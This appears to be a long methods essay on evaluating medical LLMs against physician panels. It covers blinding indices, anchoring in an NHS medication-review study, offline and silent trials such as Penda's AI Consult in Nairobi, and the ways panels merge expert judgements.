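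A physician's guess about who wrote an answer may affect the score, even when the guess is wrong. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, gave 43 mental health clinicians pairs of replies to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, one by an expert and one by an LLM. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time. Replies they believed were by an expert averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality and 4.12 for emotional empathy, while those they believed were by AI averaged 2.93 and 2.42. However, the clinicians may have concluded that an expert wrote a reply because they liked it.

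If physicians give higher scores to text they believe a human expert wrote, their wrong guesses about the source can bias a comparison, because those guesses don't always fall evenly on all the systems. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists compared differential diagnoses by an AI system, CaBot, with those of the physicians who had discussed the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The internists named the source correctly in just 16 of 62 trials, well below chance, so they usually mistook one for the other. They also rated CaBot higher on every measure, and some of that lead might reflect respect for the human expert they thought had written its text.

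Investigators can check the blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each answer. Bang's Blinding Index is the number of correct guesses for one source minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". Zero means that the blinding held, and values between −0.2 and 0.2 usually count as good. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, the index was 0.007 for material from the AI and −0.031 for material from junior radiologists. By the same formula, Bulla's raters reach 0.40 on the chatbots' answers and 0.93 on the doctors'. It's better to ask for the guesses after all the scoring is done. The senior radiologists in the ultrasound study had to guess before they gave their own diagnosis, which put the question of authorship in their minds just before they made that judgment.

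Length is the most awkward clue to an answer's source because it can also affect the score directly. In Li's study, the six models rank almost the same on completeness as on length, with only Kimi and DeepSeek swapping places. Li and colleagues warn that length alone may explain part of the longest answers' high scores. In Feng's study, every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two. But longer answers may actually be better. Among the doctors' answers in Bulla's study, the longer ones also scored higher, and some of the short ones contained little beyond "see your ophthalmologist".

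The simplest controls are to give people and models the same word limit and to show all answers in the same format. Feng and colleagues also treated citations as a possible clue to an answer's source and showed them to only a third of their physicians. Each of these controls makes the test less like the product doctors would use. A system that normally writes 240 words with links may be quite different when limited to 80 words without them.

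Formatting cannot control for physicians' familiarity with a tool. About half of the physicians in Feng's study had accounts with OpenEvidence, the specialised tool that won the comparison. Its advantage was smaller among physicians without accounts. Regular users may have recognised its style or come to like it.

### Anchoring in the NHS medication study

Hiding the source doesn't help when a physician can see the system's opinion while deciding what is wrong with a patient. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) worked under this condition and tried to measure its effect in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*.

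Researchers gave patient records from the English National Health Service (NHS) to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The system had to flag patients whose medication needed a change, list the issues and propose an intervention. One experienced clinician, who had not helped develop the system, then reviewed 277 patients. While looking at the system's output, the clinician marked each issue as right or wrong, noted anything missed and judged the proposed intervention. These marks also determined the reference answer for whether each patient had a problem.

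The system had flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems, as well as 12 of the other 71. The two therefore agreed on whether there were problems for 265 of the 277 patients, or 95.7%.

The system did much worse on the details. Only 130 outputs (46.9%) were fully correct, and 59 of those were for patients who needed no change. Among the 206 patients who did need a change, the system got every issue and the intervention right for 71, about a third.

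The output also varied considerably between runs. The team ran the system ten times per patient and had an AI judge score each result from 0 to 1. On average, the scores for a patient's best and worst runs differed by 0.55. The judge was fairly consistent. The typical standard deviation was 0.04 when it rescored the same output, compared with 0.19 between runs of the system.

### Does the 87.8% ceiling hold up?

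Normand and colleagues used the reruns to estimate anchoring. A patient whom the system had flagged was flagged again in 96.4% of reruns. One whom it had not flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9%. They put these rates together as follows:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

They treat this as the highest accuracy that the system's own consistency allows. The clinician agreed with the system 7.9 points more often than that, and they call the difference the minimum effect of anchoring. The number doesn't adequately support that conclusion, though the reasoning is appealing because it seems odd that a doctor could agree with a system more often than the system agrees with itself.

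One small fault is that the formula applies the rerun rates to the wrong groups. It uses the 206 patients in whom the *clinician* found a problem and the 71 in whom the clinician did not, but the rates belong to the 218 patients whom the *system* had flagged and the 59 it had not. With the right groups, the system's agreement with itself is 89.3%.

The larger fault is treating self-agreement as a ceiling on accuracy, which can be higher. Suppose a patient needs a change and the system recommends one in eight runs out of ten. Any one run is right 80% of the time, but two runs agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In general, if two runs agree with probability *c*, the average accuracy can be as high as (1 + √(2*c* − 1)) / 2. For *c* = 0.893, that is 94.3%, assuming that the reruns behaved like the run the clinician saw. The observed 95.7% is barely above this limit, and its 95% confidence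 interval starts at 92.6%, so chance could account for the difference.

The team's choice of patients adds another problem. To select 100 of the original 300, the team ran the system first and then picked 50 patients the system had flagged and 50 it had not. After exclusions, this set supplied 44 of the 59 unflagged patients. The figure of 62.9% therefore rests mostly on people chosen because one run had not flagged them, in some cases presumably by luck. The system also did better on this set. Among patients in whom the clinician found no problem, it correctly left 44 of 49 unflagged, compared with only 15 of 22 among the other patients.

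Both the accuracy and the supposed ceiling depend on how many patients of each kind the team included. Normand and colleagues estimate that among people in the general population without known prescribing risks, 41.5% have a problem and the system is 95.5% accurate. With those proportions, their formula would give the same clinician and system a ceiling of 76.8% and an anchoring effect of almost 19 points.

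Some anchoring still seems likely, mostly where the system had raised no concern, but its size is unknown. The best evidence for it is probably that the clinician agreed with the system about all 59 unflagged patients, although the rerun rate implies that another run would have flagged about 22 of them. People can easily look less closely at a record after reading that nothing needs doing. However, the clinician also rejected 12 flags outright and found issues the system had missed in at least 28 other patients.

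Anchoring may also have affected a second result. The team turned the clinician's comments into an answer key and used it to compare six model configurations. The configuration whose output the clinician had seen scored highest, at 0.459, ahead of the same model at two other settings (0.435 and 0.426). An answer key built around one system's answers could easily produce a lead that small.

### Judging first

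Physicians should record and lock their own verdict on the patient before they see the system's output. Normand's software came close to this, since its first screen showed only the patient's record, but it asked only whether there was enough information to judge. Also asking whether the patient needed a change, and which one, would have captured an independent opinion. Physicians may revise their verdict after seeing the output, since the system sometimes points out something they overlooked, but the team should keep both versions.

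*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before making their own assessment with clinicians who saw it afterwards. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic cases and the second 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so being pulled towards its answers mostly helped. This influence is useful in a clinic, but in an evaluation it means that the physician is no longer an independent check on the AI.

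Judging first takes longer, because the physician must work through every record from scratch instead of checking a list. Normand and colleagues had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data, and only clinicians who already had access could take part. They chose one unblinded reviewer and many patients over several blinded reviewers and fewer patients. That was a sensible choice for their main aim of cataloguing the ways the system fails, but a poor one for measuring accuracy.

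To save time, physicians can judge just a random subset, perhaps 60 of the 277 patients, before seeing the system's output, to test whether agreement drops. But a physician's own verdict can also bias their rating of the output. With two physicians, each can write the reference answers for half of the cases and rate the system's output on the other half. This avoids both biases with little extra work, but each reference answer then rests on one person's opinion.

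## Running the evaluation offline

Researchers use "offline" in two senses. Chen and colleagues use it for an isolated environment, a local set-up without internet access, like the one MEDSYN's two physicians worked in. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, use it for stored-case evaluation, testing on recorded or written cases so that none of the system's output reaches a patient. Either can occur without the other. For example, a physician can review a stored case on a laptop with internet access, and a hospital can run a disconnected model whose advice doctors follow on the ward.

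What isolation achieves depends on who is cut off.

| Cut off from the internet | What this prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | Physicians looking up a published case or asking a chatbot | Records leave the hospital; the AI system searches the web |
| AI system only | The system sending records out or searching the web | Physicians look up the case or paste it into a chatbot |
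| Both | All of the above | The system saw the case in training; a physician remembers it |

MEDSYN belongs in the first row, at least for the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 run on companies' servers, so the team had to send them the cases over the internet. A model on a remote server may still have no web search, so a report should include both where the model ran and whether it could search the web.

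### Do the reasons hold up?

Privacy is a reason to isolate the AI system. If patient records may not leave the hospital, the team needs a model it can run on the hospital's own machines, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models. Normand's team, for example, ran an open model on NHS records inside a secure environment. The drawback is that the results apply to the model that fits the rules, which may not be the one doctors would want to use.

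Removing names and other identifiers is the usual alternative. Korom and colleagues did this with notes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, so that physicians in other countries could rate them. Penda trains its clinicians to keep identifiers out of their notes, but its data team still found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. That rate is low, but a rare disease combined with an unusual job can identify someone without a name. Privacy is not a reason to run the evaluation offline when the cases come from a journal, since anyone with a subscription can read them.

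When a test is built from published cases, the risk that physicians will look up the answers is a much better reason to keep them offline. Searching for a few distinctive symptoms may lead straight to the article. Disconnecting the AI system doesn't remove any cases it memorised during training, and MEDSYN's cases go back to 2015. Using recent cases reduces this risk. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) kept its 56 newest cases as a hidden test set, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. A figure caption calls the cases "provably outside the training corpora", but this holds only for that majority.

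A physician who consults an AI model no longer provides a human baseline. Asking physicians not to open a chatbot is no longer enough to prevent this, because an ordinary search may show them an AI-written summary they didn't ask for. Taking the test computer offline solves the problem on that computer, but physicians can still use their phones. Investigators who want a human baseline therefore have to supervise the sessions or at least ask participants afterwards whether they consulted AI.

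Isolation, which is also meant to give everyone the same information, gives physicians and the LLM the same case file but can't equalise what they already know. An LLM has absorbed a great deal from textbooks and guidelines, while a physician without references has only her memory. A ban on outside resources can therefore disadvantage the physician far more, even though it applies equally to both.

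Patients are safe during the evaluation because the cases come from old records and nobody acts on the output. A team that switches to current patients loses that protection, even if the computer stays disconnected.

### A working set-up

A panel that only rates text doesn't need a live model. The team can run the system on every case in advance, save the answers and load them into a rating program on a disconnected laptop. This works for commercial models too if the team is allowed to send the cases to an outside provider; otherwise the model also has to run locally. A small study needs about as much software as Chen's interface, which showed the physicians each case, recorded their answers and exported everything to a spreadsheet file at the end.

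Saving answers in advance also makes it easy to keep several per case. One study described below collected 60 from each model for each scenario. The physicians can't read that many, but they can read one chosen at random, and researchers can compare it with the rest to see whether it was typical.

Full isolation is harder when the test is interactive. Nori's physicians had to question a second LLM that held the case file, and that model, OpenAI's o4-mini, runs on remote servers. A team running such a test can block every network address except the one it needs, or run a smaller model locally and check that it answers properly.

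Without a good log, nobody can later establish what the physicians rated. It should contain:

- the exact model version and the date of each run, since a provider may update a model without changing its name;
- the full prompt, the settings that control randomness, and any tools such as web search;
- every raw answer, including refusals and runs that failed;
- the version of the case file;
- when each physician opened a case, answered it and changed the answer.

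The prompt should be frozen, so that nobody edits it after seeing results on the test cases. Otherwise the team may unintentionally tune the system to those cases. Nori and colleagues hid their 56 cases from the developers and ran nothing on them until the methods were final. Freezing is harder in a clinic, where the first weeks of use reveal faults that the team ought to fix. Penda adjusted its prompts and alert thresholds during the first month of live use, and Korom and colleagues based their main analysis on the following seven weeks. This compromise is reasonable as long as the report covers both periods, as theirs does.

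### What isolation does to the human baseline

At work, physicians check doses, read guidelines and ask colleagues, particularly when a case is unusual. A baseline without references measures what they can remember and work out alone, which is worth knowing but differs from how well they practise.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI ran into this problem with their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player gets two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Another LLM judges the final diagnosis, and a third component adds up what the tests would have cost.

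The AI system in the study, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play five doctors with different jobs, such as tracking the most likely diseases, arguing against the leading diagnosis or objecting to expensive tests. For the human baseline, the team recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, completed an average of 36 each, and spent 11.8 minutes per case.

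| | Cases | Correct diagnosis (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost-limited | 304 | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use outside resources, including search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and some search engines now show AI-generated summaries. They wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities".

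Both reasons are sound, but together they produce a baseline unlike ordinary clinical practice. A family doctor who met one of these patients would read about the findings, phone somebody and probably refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede most of this, calling the physicians' score a first-order approximation and acknowledging that doctors normally have search engines, textbooks, colleagues and even LLMs. They defend the choice of generalists on the grounds that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and they leave open whether it is fairer to compare an AI system with one physician or a whole hospital team.

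The different sets of cases are a smaller worry. The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians compares its score on 304 cases with theirs on 56, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so comparing both on the same 56 cases would probably widen the gap. Grading errors by the judge don't seem to explain the gap either. When physicians regraded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from people, they disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

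No physicians took the test with references, so we don't know how much the ban lowered the 19.9% score. References might well have narrowed the 60-point gap, particularly for doctors who had the right idea but couldn't recall the name of a rare disease, but it's hard to believe they would have closed it on cases this hard. The instructions may also have lowered the score. The team set no time limit but asked the physicians to finish as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to move on.

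MEDSYN shows that a human score depends on more than access to references. Its two physicians also worked without references on cases from the same journal, yet they scored 72.11%. They had all the evidence, a list of options, far more experience and a colleague to consult. Neither score can be taken as how doctors in general perform on *New England Journal* cases.

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented the benchmark and MAI-DxO to a wider audience. The paper is more cautious than that title and says its results don't yet establish how well the system would work in clinical use.

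A team can copy guidelines, a drug formulary and a few textbooks onto the disconnected machine, which gives physicians much of what they normally use without giving them the published case or a chatbot. Another option, used for one of the baselines described earlier, is to allow the usual references and forbid only AI. If the cases are unpublished, there is little reason to ban any part of web search except the AI summaries. The best option would be to give each physician references for a random half of the cases. Comparing the two halves would show how much worse physicians do without them, and even a panel of two or three could produce a rough estimate if it answered enough cases.

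### What stored cases leave out

In a stored case, a doctor has already asked the questions, decided which answers mattered and written them down in medical language. Nori's benchmark restores part of this work by making the player ask the questions, but the Gatekeeper that answers them is easier to interview than most patients. Its answers are in clinical terms, with none of the forgetting, exaggeration or embarrassment that can affect a patient's account. When a player ordered a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians flagged only eight of the 508 replies they reviewed, which suggests that the invented results were at least competent.

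Real records are also often missing information. Case writers and checkers tend to remove incomplete cases, as MEDSYN's did, and a system that does well on the cases that are left may do badly when a record lacks, for example, the patient's temperature. The mix of patients is also unrepresentative. None of Nori's cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often a system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one.

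Stored cases also leave out the person using the system, which may be the largest omission when testing a chatbot aimed at the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search.

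Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

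In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because the user had left something out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users then failed to pick the right suggestion, understandably, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

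A physician panel could not have predicted this from the models' answers to the full scenarios. The raters would have seen mostly good answers, and adding more raters would not have changed that. Scores on exam questions about the same topics would not have helped either, since they were largely uncorrelated with how people fared. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the results were better than the participants' results and only weakly related to them. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on a simulated patient, including the Doctorina comparison.

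The participants weren't ill, though, and someone in real pain might describe it in more or less detail. All three models are also old now. Newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but a test that gives them the whole case can't show whether they do.

### What happened in the Nairobi clinics

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, in the Penda clinics where clinicians used it. These clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reads their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red means the clinician has to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

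From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from or that the study concerned an AI tool.

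In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for Penda.

Testing on stored cases would have missed much of what determined the result. An early version gave its advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, by which time the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool also became much slower when many clinics used it at once. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda sped up the tool, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared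 with colleagues, and the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it.

The raters saw only what the clinicians had written, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. Adding physicians to the panel would not have fixed this. By the end, a typical note had about 600 characters in the group using the tool and 490 in the other. A clinician who records a question she would have asked anyway gets a better rating without having given better care. This seems most likely in history-taking, which had the largest improvement, 31.8%. The drop in wrong prescriptions is harder to explain by longer notes, so some of the benefit is probably real.

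On follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Their answers are also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after an inappropriate prescription (7.9%) than when all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), presumably because they had received the drugs they wanted.

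A later randomised trial at Penda mainly measured patient outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved decisions among more than 9,600 patients but did not significantly change their short-term outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, a medical news site. Failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between these rates is about 0.6 percentage points either way, and somewhat more after accounting for the grouping of patients by clinician. A physician panel had found fewer errors in the same clinics, but nobody has yet shown that patients recovered more often as a result.

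HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, only three of which had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Silent trials

A team can test a system on current patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs in the hospital or clinic where doctors would use it, but the people treating the patients don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list what a silent trial can test besides accuracy, including data security, the thresholds for raising an alarm and whether the system fits into the hospital's operations.

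*The silent trial* (2022) shows why the step is worthwhile. It tested a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. On stored data the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it would rank a random infant with the condition above a random infant without it 90% of the time. On new patients, whose care did not depend on the model, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from those in the stored data. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

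One collapse doesn't prove that stored-case results usually fail, but it isn't the only example. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that good results on old data frequently didn't last in new settings, though one monitored system stayed stable. The evidence is skewed towards radiology and rich countries. The review also offers little evidence on silent trials of LLMs, because its main LLM studies were safety tests before deployment.

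There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. A separate 2026 review in *Nature Health* found wide variation in methods and measures. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials relied on metrics of no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. McCradden leads an international project to write guidance and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

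A silent trial gives a small physician panel two advantages over stored cases. The treating doctor's decision can serve as a human baseline, made under normal conditions with references, colleagues and the patient at hand. The system's opinion also can't have influenced that decision, because the doctor never saw it. The panel can then compare the doctor's plan with the system's without knowing which is which, and what later happens to the patient can settle some of the disagreements. The comparison is still uneven, because the doctor could examine the patient while the system could only read the record.

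Hiding the output also keeps it from affecting patients' outcomes. If a live system warns that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the warning looks false in the data. El Arab and colleagues describe how this feedback loop can make a successful system seem to get worse. In a silent trial nobody acts on the warning, so the team can see whether it was right.

Because clinicians don't see the advice in a silent trial, the trial can't show what they would do with it. Penda could have used shadow mode to measure how often AI Consult raised a red alert, but not to find out that clinicians would ignore many of those alerts. A silent trial is barely possible for a chatbot that talks to patients, since there is no conversation to observe until somebody uses it.

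An offline evaluation can be easier to get approved than a live trial. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS project, the hospitals' governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation because the AI's output was hidden from radiologists. Requirements differ elsewhere. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, researchers in the United States can expect a quicker ethics review, but also a formal decision on whether the system counts as a medical device.

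A silent trial still has ethical problems. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that hidden predictions complicate informed consent and equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better that justifies assigning patients at random. Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, and one of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden system had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the clinician had seen them. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts. The display was unreliable at the time, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

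Investigators should therefore decide before a silent trial whether anyone will watch the hidden output, and what that person must do about an alarm that looks serious and correct. Intervening spoils the data for that patient, but the team can report such cases separately. If nobody will watch, the investigators should state this in the protocol and make sure the ethics committee knows it before approving the trial.

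## Turning several judgements into one answer

A scoring program usually needs one reference answer per case, but three physicians may give three different answers. The rule for merging them affects the answer key, which cases stay in the test and the AI system's score. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review of 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022, found that experts judged each case individually in 33% of the studies. In 27% they discussed every case together, in 11% they discussed only the cases they disagreed on, and in 8% another expert settled the disagreements. In about a fifth, the reviewers couldn't tell from the report how the panel had decided.

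The table lists the main rules, which teams often combine. One of them is the Delphi process, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's replies and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint discussion from the start | The best argument wins | Everyone's time, at the same hour, on every case | Who thought what, and whether anyone disagreed |
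| Independent answers, then discussion | People change their minds for good reasons | A full reading each, plus meetings | Errors that everyone made, since nobody discusses them |
| Majority vote | Errors are mostly independent and there are few possible answers | At least three readers | A lone dissenter who was right |
| Third reader for disagreements | The third reader is at least as good as the others | One more physician, for disputed cases only | One person's habits, which decide all the hard cases |
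| Adjudication only above a set gap | Small gaps don't matter | Little | Frequent small gaps, or one rater's steady leniency |
| Averaging | Points on the scale are evenly spaced and errors cancel out | Little | A serious objection from one rater |
| Unanimity | Contested cases are bad cases | Discarded cases | How hard the original set was |
| Delphi rounds | People revise sensibly when they see the group's view | Weeks of waiting, and dropouts | Pressure to move towards the middle |

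### When a vote helps

Suppose three physicians each answer yes-or-no cases correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one physician's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such physicians, the majority would be right in 94.2%.

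Physicians' errors may not be independent. Physicians who read the same case face the same blurred image or missing blood test, and those who trained together may share habits too. Suppose that everybody gets half of the cases right because they are easy, while each physician is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each still scores 80% overall, but the majority is right on only 64.8% of the hard cases and 82.4% of all cases. Voting then gives only a quarter of the benefit it would give if errors were independent, even though the physicians didn't copy each other. If a case is so misleading that each physician has only a 40% chance of getting it right, voting lowers that chance to 35.2%.

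Shared errors do similar damage when two physicians check cases before a test. If each wrongly passes a bad case 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both pass it 0.2² = 4% of the time. More generally, two physicians with the same error rate *q* both pass it with probability

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair passes 12% of bad cases, three times as many. A team normally doesn't know the correlation, because it doesn't know which cases are bad. It could find out roughly by planting some cases with deliberate faults among the real ones and counting how many get past both physicians.

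Voting also works best when there are few possible answers, as in HealthBench, where a majority of physicians had to approve certain scoring criteria. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes on a five-stage scale. The majority grade became the reference answer, and the team discarded any eye that received three different grades. Free-text diagnoses would split the vote more often, and somebody also has to decide whether "heart failure" and "dilated cardiomyopathy" count as the same answer.

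### Why two physicians are a special case

When two physicians disagree, there is no majority to settle the answer. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right in 64% of yes-or-no cases, both wrong in 4%, and in disagreement in 32%. Tossing a coin or always following the senior doctor would settle half of the disagreements correctly and bring the pair to 80%, the same as either physician alone.

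A second physician therefore improves the answers only if the pair can tell, better than chance, which of them is right. Discussion may well help, since one of them may have noticed something the other missed. If they chose the right answer in three disagreements out of four, the pair would be right 88% of the time. But the more senior or more confident physician can also prevail, and a pair has no third member to back the quieter one. When the pair records only a joint answer, as MEDSYN's did, readers can't tell how often the two physicians disagreed.

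When two physicians disagree, a third usually decides the case, preferably without seeing the first two answers. If she is also right 80% of the time, the final answer is right in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of cases. This is the same as if all three voted on every case, but she has to read only about a third of them. In practice she will probably be right less than 80% of the time, because disputed cases tend to be hard.

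According to *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, panels whose members judged alone often consisted of just two experts, with no explanation of what happened when the two disagreed.

### Discussing every case together

Radiologists have long used joint discussion, which they call "consensus reading". *Simple steps for improving multiple-reader studies in radiology* examined 29 studies from 1995 in which several people read the images. Thirteen relied entirely on consensus reading, and only seven of the 29 described how the readers' interpretations had differed.

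Some studies still have experts decide on each answer together. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, had five specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience, together review 110 photographs of mouths. All five had to agree on a diagnosis for each photograph, and ChatGPT-4o matched the panel's answer for 85 of the 100 that showed a lesion. The team kept no individual ratings and described kappa, the usual measure of agreement between raters, as "not applicable" because there was only one label per case.

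It would have applied if each specialist had written down a diagnosis before the discussion, which takes perhaps a minute per photograph. Without those separate diagnoses, the 85% could mean agreement with five people who independently reached the same diagnosis or with the most persuasive of the five. The panel also judged ten of the system's 15 wrong answers to be at least plausible, though anchoring to its own diagnosis may have affected that judgement.

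### Answering alone, then discussing

In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025), three sexual health physicians separately rated chatbots' answers to questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic. The team reduced each rating to one of two categories, such as correct or incorrect, and the physicians then met to discuss the answers on which they disagreed. With three raters and two categories, every discussion began with one physician disagreeing with the other two.

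The published percentages fit 576 judgements per chatbot, three for each of the 192 answers in the analysis, which suggests that the team didn't fully merge the ratings. The best chatbot was correct 85.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.1% to 88.0%. That interval would be right for 576 separate answers, but three physicians who read the same answer and then discuss it don't provide as much evidence about a chatbot as three separate answers would. For 192 answers, the interval should run from about 80% to 90%.

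The best-known comparison of voting and discussion concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from photographs on a five-point scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately, then discuss each disagreement until they resolved it. Individually, the specialists had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final answers classed as moderate or worse. Their majority vote detected 88.1%, and only discussion identified the remaining 11.9%.

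This comparison favours discussion by design, because the discussed answer is the standard and so automatically scores 100%. The causes of error are better evidence that discussion helped. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' final answer on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these and attributed 36% of the differences to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and 20% to artefacts such as dust on the lens. A grader who is alone in spotting a microaneurysm would be outvoted, but in a discussion can point it out for colleagues to check.

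The final answers can't show how often all three specialists missed the same disease, because the specialists discussed only photographs on which they disagreed. When all three overlooked the disease, "no disease" was treated as the correct answer, so the miss wasn't counted. A majority vote detected 88.1% of cases, which fits the roughly 87–89% expected if the specialists' misses were independent, but that figure leaves out any cases all three missed.

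The specialists also used the discussions to settle boundaries that the grading scale leaves vague, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice. This probably made the answer key more consistent, but it also made the key partly a convention among three people. A competent ophthalmologist who had not taken part could be marked wrong for placing a boundary elsewhere.

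Errors in the majority-vote answers apparently hid most of a real improvement in the team's AI system. When the system was given sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 1% measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the answers reached through discussion.

### Would another panel have agreed?

If a panel discusses each case until everyone agrees, its answers will always look certain, even if a different panel would have answered differently. Checking this requires a second panel to grade the same cases.

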